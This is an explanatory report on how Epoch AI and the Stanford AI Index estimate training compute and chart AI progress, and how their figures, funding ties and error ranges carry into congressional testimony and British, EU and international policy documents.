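# How charts of AI progress enter legislation, testimony and government reports

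## The AI Index, Epoch AI and how their estimates are made

Charts of AI progress show how the computing used to train AI models, the cost of training them, or their scores on standard tests have changed over the years. Legislators and officials use these charts to judge how fast the technology is advancing, and sometimes to decide which models need special rules. Most of the charts they use come from the AI Index at Stanford University and from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Both are trackers, organisations that collect data on AI progress and publish it as regularly updated charts.

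The quantity that matters most for law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Totals for recent models are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Several American rules set a threshold of 10^26. Developers know the totals for their own models, but legislators choosing a threshold usually don't and have to work from outsiders' estimates.

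### Two trackers, one dataset

The AI Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and released its first annual report in 2017. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published the ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, in April 2026. The computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault co-chair the steering committee that directs the work. Most members are academics, but the committee also includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. The report has nine chapters, on subjects from research and development to public opinion, and comes with raw data and an online tool for comparing 36 countries.

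Stanford HAI relies on philanthropic support, according to its *AI Index* page. An unofficial wiki about the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the supporting partners as Google, the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the IT company Infosys.

Epoch AI is younger and more specialised than the AI Index. It began with a paper on the history of training compute, for which a few researchers gathered figures on a little over 100 models. Seven of them launched the organisation in 2022, with the research group Rethink Priorities as fiscal sponsor, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, though Epoch's website now gives 2021 as the founding year. It became an independent nonprofit in early 2025. That year it raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million, and it ended the year with 21 full-time staff (Epoch AI, 2026). Besides its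 database of models, it publishes data on benchmarks, chips, data centres and AI companies, nearly all of it free to download and reuse.

Epoch AI gets most of its money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Among the donations listed with an amount on Epoch's *Funders* page, about $48 million has come from Coefficient since June 2022, almost half of it in a single grant of October 2026. All the other donations with listed amounts total little more than $2 million. Epoch also does paid work for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government and the AI Index. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It does not lobby or recommend policies, but it is willing to describe a policy's effects, such as how many developers a given compute threshold would cover.

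The importance of these ties is easy to overstate. Epoch discloses them and publishes its data and methods, so outsiders could check any number changed to suit a client. The clearest lapse involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch told contributors where the money came from only if they asked. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla called this a mistake.

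A more practical problem is that the two trackers are not independent sources on AI models. They share a backer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). More importantly, the AI Index takes its data on notable models from Epoch instead of collecting its own. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the Index's first chapter, warns that the dataset is a manual selection and "not a census of all AI models". When an official document cites Epoch for one compute figure and the AI Index for another, both figures very likely come from the same dataset.

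### How a model becomes a point on a chart

Epoch's staff first find models for their database through a weekly automated search and by watching news, company releases and benchmarks. They usually add prominent models within days, but obscure ones may take months. The only requirements are that a model is reliably documented and was actually trained. At the latest count in Epoch AI's *Records*, the database held 3,731 models.

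Far fewer of them, 1,128, count as notable, and the best-known charts show only these. Epoch AI, in *Inclusion*, sets out the rule. A model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score models)
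- historical significance on a par with the above
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that the model is just as notable for some other reason

The rule has changed over time, and the database's front page, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, still gives an older threshold of 1,000 citations. When a family of models comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers to record the version that took the most compute. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin before 2010.

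One of the AI Index's most prominent findings is that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, while universities on their own produced one. The Index lists Epoch's criteria for notable models, "such as" state-of-the-art advances, historical significance and citations, but doesn't mention that training cost is another. Including models because they were expensive to train brings in many from companies and hardly any from universities. Industry's lead is surely real, but the exact percentage depends partly on the selection rule, and it's hard to tell how much. The summary at the front of the same report simplified the finding before any official used it, applying the 90% figure to "notable frontier models". Epoch defines frontier models as a much smaller group, those in the top five or top ten by training compute when they came out, depending on which page of its documentation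 one reads.

Next the model needs a compute figure, which only 1,429 of the 3,731 have. If the developer has published a total, Epoch enters that. Otherwise somebody has to estimate it, and Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, describes two main methods. The one Epoch prefers is to count the operations:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens are counted each time.

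DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, makes a good example, because its developer published the inputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts": it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so that just 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Hence:

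**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

This is about a third of the EU threshold. Epoch correctly says to use only the active parameters for such models, since the idle ones do no arithmetic. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation**

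Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, an earlier guide by several of Epoch's founders (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues), suggested assuming 30% for language models, though they were unsure of the best value.

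The two methods agree closely when the facts are good. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch's notes give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from counting, a difference of 9%. They can disagree when a fact is missing, as with DeepSeek-V3. The main phase of its training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. An H800 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 30–50% utilisation gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that contains the counted figure. But DeepSeek did much of the work on 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. An analyst who assumed the 8-bit speed and the usual utilisation would get 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24, which almost reaches the EU threshold. (Working backwards from the counted figure, the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak.) Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when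 it can.

The total leaves some things out whichever method one uses. The formula, applied to the 14.8 trillion tokens, misses the later stages of DeepSeek's training, which took only about 4% of the chip-hours. The total also excludes experiments that the company ran beforehand, as does the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of the run. Epoch doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although it uses far fewer computing resources.

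Neither method works well for many of the models that regulators care about most. The AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems, and the formulas need those inputs. Epoch then has to rely on leaks, what it knows of a company's hardware, or benchmark scores. To estimate an undisclosed model's compute from benchmark scores, Epoch takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, and reads off the compute implied by the model's scores. It restricts the comparison to models of similar efficiency where it can. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, which would be circular.

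Epoch gives each record a confidence grade because the estimates differ so much in quality. Since June 2024, each grade has stood for a specific range, which Epoch expects to contain the true value nine times out of ten. The right-hand column below applies each range to an estimate of exactly 10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | Error either way | Range around 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
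| Likely | 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

A record is "confident" if the developer reported the details, or if the only guess involved is an ordinary one about utilisation. DeepSeek-V3 should qualify, and three times its estimate is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. "Likely" covers cases with a more serious gap. Epoch's example is a medical model called MedBERT, for which nobody reported the number format, so the estimate could be off by a factor of four. "Speculative" estimates rest almost entirely on plausible guesses about training time and hardware. GPT-4 is in this group because Epoch had only second-hand reports. A speculative estimate of 10^25 can't establish whether a model is above the EU threshold, or rule out that it is above the American one (see the bottom row of the table).

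A trend line is more reliable than the individual estimates it is fitted to. Analysts usually fit it with a regression on the logarithm of compute. If the logarithm to base 10 rises by *b* each year along the best-fitting line, compute grows by a factor of 10^*b* each year. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI puts this annual growth factor at roughly 5x, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Random errors in the estimates for single models mostly cancel out in such a fit, but errors in the same direction do not, which is a concern when developers disclose the least about the newest models. If every current estimate were three times the true value while those from five years ago were correct, true growth of 4x a year would look like 5x.

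Finally, the estimates go on a chart, nearly always with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 10^23 to 10^24 is as tall as the step from 10^24 to 10^25, and steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. This is the only sensible way to fit these numbers on a page, but it makes errors look tiny. The AI Index's chart of training compute by sector has an axis that covers 18 powers of ten, so an error by a factor of 3 moves a point by less than 3% of the axis, and an error by a factor of 31 moves it by only about 8%. The Index also labels the axis in petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP), so a reader looking for the EU threshold has to convert it to 10 billion petaFLOP, an unmarked point a third of the way up from "1B" to "1T".

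The error ranges tend to get lost when the data is republished. Epoch's own charts mark speculative points with a small question mark. The AI Index colours the points by sector or country and explains the estimation methods in a footnote, which links to Epoch's documentation but gives no ranges. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which also republishes the data, at least lets readers colour the points by whether the developer reported the figure or Epoch estimated it.

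A republished chart also shows the data as it stood on one date. Epoch updates its file daily and keeps adding old models as well as new ones. The 2026 AI Index uses a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and warns that its totals for past years may not match those in the previous edition. Two official documents can therefore give different counts for the same year even if both copied their sources correctly.

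### The International AI Safety Report

Many tracker figures reach governments through the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might manage them. Participating governments agreed to support such a review at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissions the report and provides its secretariat. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute, including people from the trackers. An advisory panel includes nominees of some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report doesn't make policy recommendations or state any government's position.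 Officials can still cite it as a report their own government helped set up, which gives a chart in it more standing than the same chart has on Epoch's website.

### Compute, cost and benchmarks

Official documents often use three kinds of tracker chart. Compute charts plot the FLOP estimates described above. Cost charts estimate the dollar cost of the same training runs, which requires further assumptions. The main one is whether to count the share of the hardware's value that a run uses up or the price of renting the same chips by the hour. Epoch has a cost figure for only 225 models, 6% of its database. Benchmark charts plot test scores over time, often against a line for "human performance". The scores are measured rather than estimated, but interpreting them depends on what the test covers and which people took it to produce the human line.

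## How tracker data gets into official documents

A tracker's figure can reach an official document because someone who works for the tracker wrote part of the document or briefed the officials who did. An official may also find the chart online and copy it, or a witness at a hearing may cite it in a footnote. Unlike a footnote, a private briefing usually leaves no record that anyone can check years later, so the easiest cases to document aren't necessarily the most influential.

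### Why officials use so few sources

Officials depend on trackers mainly because AI developers disclose so little. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, gives this as the reason for the organisation's data work in Epoch AI's 2025 statement of its mission. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* gives an idea of the scale. Of 102 notable models from 2025, developers kept the training code of 81 to themselves and made it open source for only four. (A newer snapshot of Epoch's data has raised the year's total from the 95 in the earlier version of the same edition.)

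Even researchers with good contacts have trouble getting information about how AI models are trained. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that Sevilla co-wrote, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say that DeepSeek was the only company with a new reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

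An official who needs a compute figure for a recent model can cite Epoch's estimate for free in a minute. The alternatives are to ask the developer, who may well refuse, or to spend days reproducing the estimate. So officials rely more on trackers as developers disclose less, but the lack of disclosure is also making the trackers' estimates worse.

### Tracker staff as authors

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had more than 30 writers, including Anson Ho of Epoch AI (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). One of the four "core writers", Nestor Maslej, used to edit the AI Index and still works on it. The report gives his affiliation only as Stanford University, so readers won't notice the connection unless they already know about his work on the index.

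Other ties are looser. Tom Davidson, another member of the writing group, sits on Epoch's board, and Girish Sastry, also in the group, gave Epoch $100,000 for robotics research in December 2025. The informal reviewers included Sevilla, his colleague Jean-Stanislas Denain, AI Index co-chair Raymond Perrault, and Our World in Data founder Max Roser.

The list doesn't show who wrote which chapter, so it can't establish that Ho or Maslej added any particular chart. The advisory panel, senior academics, companies and civil society groups reviewed the draft, and Bengio has final responsibility. The writers would probably have used Epoch's data anyway, because they had no alternative. Involving Epoch's staff may even help, since they know how uncertain the estimates are.

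In the EU, tracker staff have worked more directly on regulation. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts with the EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models. One of the pool's six studies, by Erben and colleagues, covered how to measure training compute and when to update the threshold. Its four authors include Sevilla and Lennart Heim, both founders of Epoch. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre announced that the pool's work had informed the Commission's guidelines on which developers have duties under the AI Act.

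The study couldn't have influenced the choice of 10^25 FLOP, because EU legislators had already agreed on the Act in December 2023. It could influence only how the Commission applies that threshold or whether the Commission changes it. The study opens with a disclaimer that its contents don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

However, the study makes recommendations, which Epoch says it does not do. Epoch would answer that this rule applies to the organisation and that staff can give their own opinions. The study likewise says that no author's employer endorses it. The distinction is reasonable, but officials who see the name of Epoch's director on the cover may not draw it.

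### Briefings and paid advice

Epoch has wanted to be useful to governments from the start. Its founders wrote in the *Epoch Impact Report 2022* that they hoped to "enable better governance", partly by studying which levers can influence AI progress.

In 2025, Epoch AI's staff briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference on AI and spoke to Capitol Hill staff and the British government's AI directorate, according to Epoch's impact report for that year. These briefings were unpaid, but the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office paid Epoch for consultations. The AI Security Institute also helps provide the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which an Epoch researcher helped write.

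Little is known about what Epoch told these clients. Sevilla says that Epoch has worked repeatedly for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to inform policy decisions, and that it can't divulge details of upcoming regulation. The best-documented case is work on compute trends commissioned by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research. Epoch gave the agency a short private report on its strategic questions and published the data collected during the work.

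Clients can also put Epoch on retainer and get answers to their questions within 24 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*. An official could use a figure obtained this way without having a public page to cite.

### Charts made for quoting

Most officials never speak to anyone at Epoch. It publishes short analyses for them called "Data Insights", each built around one graph and one conclusion. Epoch published 38 in 2025, nearly three times as many as the year before, and describes them as "accessible and citable sources". The title usually states the finding, as in "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", so a busy reader can quote it without reading the analysis.

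Stanford's AI Index offers its raw data and high-resolution images of every chart in the report. Its licence lets anyone republish a chart with credit but doesn't allow altered versions, so officials who want a simpler chart have to draw their own from the data and choose which points, labels and notes to keep. They can also copy Our World in Data's version.

Epoch's examples of publications that refer to its work include an October 2025 Federal Reserve staff note on AI competition between advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's April 2025 report *Energy and AI*.

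### Witnesses and the hearing record

In the United States, congressional hearings are an especially good way to get tracker charts into official documents, because a witness can submit almost anything. Witnesses normally send the committee a written statement, usually one to three days ahead, then give a short spoken version at the hearing before members question them. In a typical invitation letter, the House Oversight Committee (2015) asked the witness to speak for at most five minutes but said the written testimony "may extend to any reasonable length".

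A witness's written statement contains the footnotes and most of the detail. Committee staff may summarise it for members, use it to draft questions and give copies to the press, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). After the hearing, the committee usually publishes a hearing record, made up of the transcript and any written statements, charts and answers to follow-up questions it adds. A chart in the record looks official, but Congress hasn't endorsed it.

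Witnesses' claims may also go unchecked. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes members' questions as a chance to clarify what witnesses have asserted, but neither it nor the 2015 guide mentions fact-checking by the committee. Witnesses at ordinary legislative hearings rarely testify under oath. According to the 2015 guide, the House's "truth in testimony" rule requires nongovernmental witnesses to disclose federal grants and contracts. Those disclosures don't show who paid for the data in the witnesses' footnotes.

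The printed record can also be incomplete. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence*, the record of a 2023 hearing, includes spoken and written statements. The House's *Shaping Tomorrow*, from 2025, prints only the spoken ones and refers readers to an online repository for the written ones. A search of only the printed volumes for citations of Epoch would miss every footnote from the second hearing.

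A figure can change meaning when it is quoted in testimony. On 16 April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), he began by saying that China's best AI is "generally considered to be about seven months behind America's". His footnote cites a single Epoch Data Insight, whose title gives the lag of Chinese models as "7 months on average since 2023". He therefore presented Epoch's average over several years as a general opinion about the present.

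The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, then summarised the hearing in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* without naming the source of the estimate. It wrote that Mahmood "reckoned" the gap to be about seven months, so a reader relying on the summary would credit the estimate to Mahmood.

Another of Mahmood's footnotes has a worse problem, because the title it cites doesn't support his claim. He says that research and experiments take up "the vast majority of computing power at many frontier developers", and cites the Data Insight about OpenAI's compute in 2024. That Data Insight covers one company in one year, and its title uses the word "most" rather than "the vast majority". The claim may still be true of other developers.

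Mahmood also included a chart of American and Chinese scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from several benchmarks into one number for each model. He argued that such a steady gap between the two countries' scores would be very unlikely if Chinese companies were innovating independently, and that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, would naturally produce it. The chart can't show what caused the gap. Readers of the hearing record could easily mistake his explanation for Epoch's because it appears right next to Epoch's data.

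Sometimes the witness helps to run the tracker. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), submitted to the Senate Commerce Committee, used AI Index figures on publications and patents to argue that the United States and China were at roughly the same point in AI development. Clark was then co-chair of the Index and had a role at Anthropic, and he disclosed both at the top of the first page. He also asked Congress to invest more in measuring and monitoring AI development at home and abroad. If governments did enough of this themselves, they would depend less on trackers like the Index.

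### Neutrality and money

Epoch has a good reputation in Washington. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a research group, called it "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles. This doesn't prove much, because the quotation comes from a survey of Epoch's audience and Epoch chose to print it. But people with quite different politics cite Epoch's data. Markus Anderljung, policy director at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, says Epoch is among the organisations he cites most, and Mahmood cites it to argue for American dominance.

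Epoch also does commissioned work for the companies it measures. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind paid it to test their models' mathematical ability. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch extrapolated current trends and judged that the potential obstacles to further scaling could probably be overcome. The company also commissioned a joint paper on how to compare models that have taken different tests, and Epoch built its Capabilities Index on that work. The chart that Mahmood showed Congress therefore uses a method that an American AI company helped to develop and pay for, though his caption credits only Epoch.

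FrontierMath is still the strongest reason for concern. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch holds back for independent tests. Epoch did not name OpenAI when it launched the benchmark in November 2024, because it needed the company's permission. It got permission shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark when other models had managed less than 2% (Fortune, 2025).

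Epoch's explanations for keeping FrontierMath's funder secret differ a little. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch's formal statement says it could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that the money came from an AI company. Both can be true if the contract kept only the company's name secret.

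Epoch AI has responded to these concerns by promising to announce industry sponsorship and data access from the outset and to keep ownership of future benchmarks. But its funding page doesn't list how much each client paid, and it may omit jobs worth less than $30,000.

Disclosure works better for some charts than for others. Outsiders can redo some of the compute estimates, but they can't redo a FrontierMath score, because the problems are private and Epoch can't share the ones that belong to OpenAI without written permission. Readers have to trust whoever ran the test, so the funding matters more.

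Trust from all camps is also a limited safeguard against charts that make AI progress look too fast. AI companies want investors to believe that AI is improving quickly, and many of the people who worry most about its dangers expect rapid progress too, including some at Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest funder. The two groups often disagree about regulation, but neither has much incentive to complain about such a chart. There's no sign that Epoch has skewed its figures to please either group.

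### Evidence of influence

The trackers' own tallies are little help in judging how much their charts matter to governments. Epoch counted 107 "notable mentions in media & reports" in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, but that total combines newspaper articles with government documents. Stanford HAI says senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the EU have referred to the AI Index, but gives no number.

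Nobody appears to have published an independent count of how often policy documents cite either tracker. The obvious tool would be Overton, a searchable index of policy documents launched in 2019. Its results would need careful handling because it counts publications by think tanks and campaign groups, as well as governments, as policy documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) describes such citation counts as a sign of attention from policymakers, "or at least from authors of policy documents", and Overton itself calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use". Overton also looks mainly for citations of books, journal articles and other documents in its own database, so it could miss a link to a chart on a website.

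A citation shows that an author knew of a figure, which is a long way from showing that the figure changed a decision. It's useful to distinguish three grades of evidence:

- Citation: an official document cites the figure.
- Calculation: its authors use the figure to work out something else, so that a different figure would have given a different result.
- Stated influence: someone who drafted the document, or a record of the drafting, says that the figure shaped the choice.

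Mahmood's footnotes are citations. He wanted the government to build up expert AI offices, and surely would have wanted the same if the gap had been five months or nine. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, gives an example of calculation. He says a report he worked on relied heavily on Epoch's data to compare Germany's computing capacity with the rest of the world's. He also says it informed conversations with senior German policymakers, though we can't tell from this what they did with it.

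The Joint Research Centre's announcement comes close to stated influence. But it credits six studies together, without naming a figure or the part of the guidelines that it affected, and the centre has an obvious interest in saying that its own project was useful. A drafter's account isn't conclusive either, since people forget, and a drafter may prefer to say that the data settled a question than to admit that it was settled by compromise. Some influence may also leave no evidence. If an Epoch analyst used a private consultation to persuade an official to drop a proposal, the published document might not mention Epoch.

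## The training-compute chart in British and international reports

The best-known chart of AI progress plots the training compute of AI models, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates. The points rise over time, and the slope of a line through them gives the annual growth factor. Between 2023 and 2026, at least seven publications from the British government and the International AI Safety Report used this chart or figures of the same kind. They state or imply growth factors from 4x to more than 11x a year.

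Growth compounds, so these differences widen quickly. Over five years, growth of 4x a year produces about a 1,000-fold increase, while 11.5x a year produces about a 200,000-fold increase.

### OpenAI's trend and Epoch's

OpenAI published the first version to attract wide attention in 2018, in a blog post called "AI and Compute" by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated that the compute of the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months. To turn a doubling time into a growth factor:

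**annual growth factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

A doubling time of 3.4 months therefore means 11.5x a year.

Four years later, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the paper from which Epoch AI grew. They covered more models over a much longer period, and all the growth rates they found were slower than OpenAI's.

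| Models | Doubling time | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Sevilla, Heim and colleagues: before 2010 | about 20 months | 1.5x |
| Sevilla, Heim and colleagues: from 2010 | about 6 months | 4x |
| Sevilla, Heim and colleagues: large-scale models from late 2015 | about 10 months | 2.3x |

OpenAI's figure measures the growth in training compute between record-holders. Its line starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and ends near AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. Sevilla's team fitted their trends to notable models more generally, so a single unusually large project affected their result much less.

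OpenAI's pace didn't last. A later Epoch analysis by Sevilla and Edu Roldán found that the compute used in frontier training runs grew about 4x a year between 2010 and 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares this with the lower peak growth rates of solar installation (1.5x a year), mobile phone adoption (2x) and human genome sequencing (3.3x).

### How the choice of models and years changes the slope

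Anyone fitting a line to this chart has to decide which models to include and what date to start from. Neither choice has a single right answer, and either can change the growth factor a lot.

The start year matters because growth sped up around 2010. Suppose compute grew by 1.5x a year in the 2000s and 4x a year in the 2010s. The average from 2000 to 2020 would be about 2.4x a year, while the average from 2010 to 2020 would be 4x. Both figures would be correct for their periods, but only the 4x would be much use for predicting the 2020s.

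The choice of models can also affect the trend line in a subtler way. Large-scale models from late 2015 onwards used 10 to 100 times more compute than other models of the time. If an analyst fits one line to all the models, these high points raise its right-hand end. The line can then be steeper than the trend among the large models alone, as the 2.3x in the table suggests.

Medians can be even more erratic. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the median training compute of notable models as 6.33 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, 3.03 × 10^24 in 2024 and 4.08 × 10^24 in 2025. The median grew 48x in the first year and 1.35x in the second, or about 8x a year on average. The paper uses 1.35x in its comparison with other growth rates, on the grounds that 2023–2024 was exceptional. A less careful writer could have cited 48x from the same table. Part of the jump may come from changes in the list of models. If one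 year's list has fewer small academic models, the median rises even if no developer has trained anything bigger.

Dividing one model's compute by another's is even less reliable, because the result depends entirely on which two models are compared. British documents have used such ratios more than once.

### Ten billion or 55 million

In March 2023, a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president, delivered the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*. The panel wrote in its introduction that the compute requirements of the largest machine-learning models had grown 10 billion times over the last 10 years. That is an average of 10x a year.

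That October, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, put the growth in training compute over the past decade at 55 million-fold, or 5.9x a year. This estimate and the earlier one came out seven months apart and differ by a factor of about 180.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first version of the International AI Safety Report, gives an example that helps show which figure is more plausible. In 2013, Google trained Word2vec, a model that turns words into lists of numbers, with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The interim report says this is around a billion times less than the frontier models of 2024 used, which puts those at about 3 × 10^25. If compute grew 55 million-fold to reach that level, the starting model used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, whereas growth of 10 billion-fold would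 mean it used about 3 × 10^15, a tenth as much as Word2vec.

The panel's figure is almost certainly too high for "the largest" models over ten years. Word2vec was a light model even for 2013, so a model a tenth of its size could not have been among the largest at the time. The discrepancy is worse because the panel wrote before the release of GPT-4, when the largest known models were smaller.

The panel may have mixed two kinds of model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gives a figure of ten billion, but for growth over 13 years rather than ten, from typical notable models in 2010 to the *largest* models in 2023. Ten billion-fold growth over 13 years is 5.9x a year, the same rate as in the Bletchley paper.

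The difference probably did not affect the panel's recommendations. The panel wanted an exascale supercomputer and more capacity for AI researchers because British facilities were falling behind those of other countries, and growth of 55 million-fold would have supported that argument just as well.

### The Bletchley chart

The UK government's Bletchley paper includes an Epoch chart of training compute that covers only OpenAI's GPT models from 2018 to 2023, as the caption makes clear. Epoch estimates that training took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for the first GPT model and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a million-fold increase in under five years. That is about 18x a year, three times the rate given in the text beside the chart.

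The chart is steep because OpenAI began with a small research model and ended with one of the most expensive training runs in the world. It therefore combines the growth of the field with the growth of one company's budget. The slope also depends heavily on GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI hasn't disclosed. If Epoch's estimate of that compute were off by a factor of 31, the limit of its range for speculative estimates, the growth factor could be anywhere from 9x to 38x.

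Officials wrote that sustaining the growth in training compute past 2030 would probably need new approaches, because developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run and find data beyond what is readily available on the internet.

### The Compute Roadmap and its evidence annex

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the plan for the country's public supercomputers and AI data centres, has no training-compute chart. It covers the trend in one sentence, predicting that demand for frontier AI compute will grow 10,000-fold before the decade ends. The sentence has no source or starting date, and the original print version has no footnote for it either.

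The figure has no starting date, so the annual growth rate it implies is unclear. Counted from July 2025, when the Roadmap came out, it implies growth of about 5.4x a year. At 4x a year, 10,000-fold growth takes a little over six and a half years, so the starting point would be early 2024. The figure plausibly comes from a 2024 Epoch study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which concluded that developers could probably do a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4.

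If the figure does come from there, the Roadmap changed it in two ways. Epoch described what would be feasible for one training run, whereas the Roadmap forecasts demand. The Roadmap also moved the starting point, since GPT-4 was more than two years old by July 2025. At 5x a year, starting two years later cuts 10,000-fold growth to 400-fold. The online version, last updated in April 2026, still has the same sentence.

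The Roadmap's main target for public computing is to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI supercomputers, twentyfold by 2030. The UK government had accepted that target months before the Roadmap appeared, in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and the Roadmap doesn't derive it from the 10,000-fold figure. If frontier training compute did grow 10,000-fold over the same period, the expanded resource would be 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than it was at the start.

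An evidence annex that the UK government (2025) published to support the Roadmap has a clearer error, because it uses a trend that ended in 2018 to describe 2025. Officials wrote that the compute of state-of-the-art training runs "has been rising seven times faster than Moore's Law", the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Their note cites a 2019 news article about OpenAI's analysis. Two years is about seven times the 3.4-month doubling time in that analysis, which explains the "seven".

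A better figure was available on Epoch's page of AI trends, which the same annex cites for the growth in training costs. The 2026 International AI Safety Report cites that page for growth in compute of 5x a year. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, between four and five times as fast as Moore's Law. So official documents don't always use a tracker's figure, even when they cite the tracker for other things.

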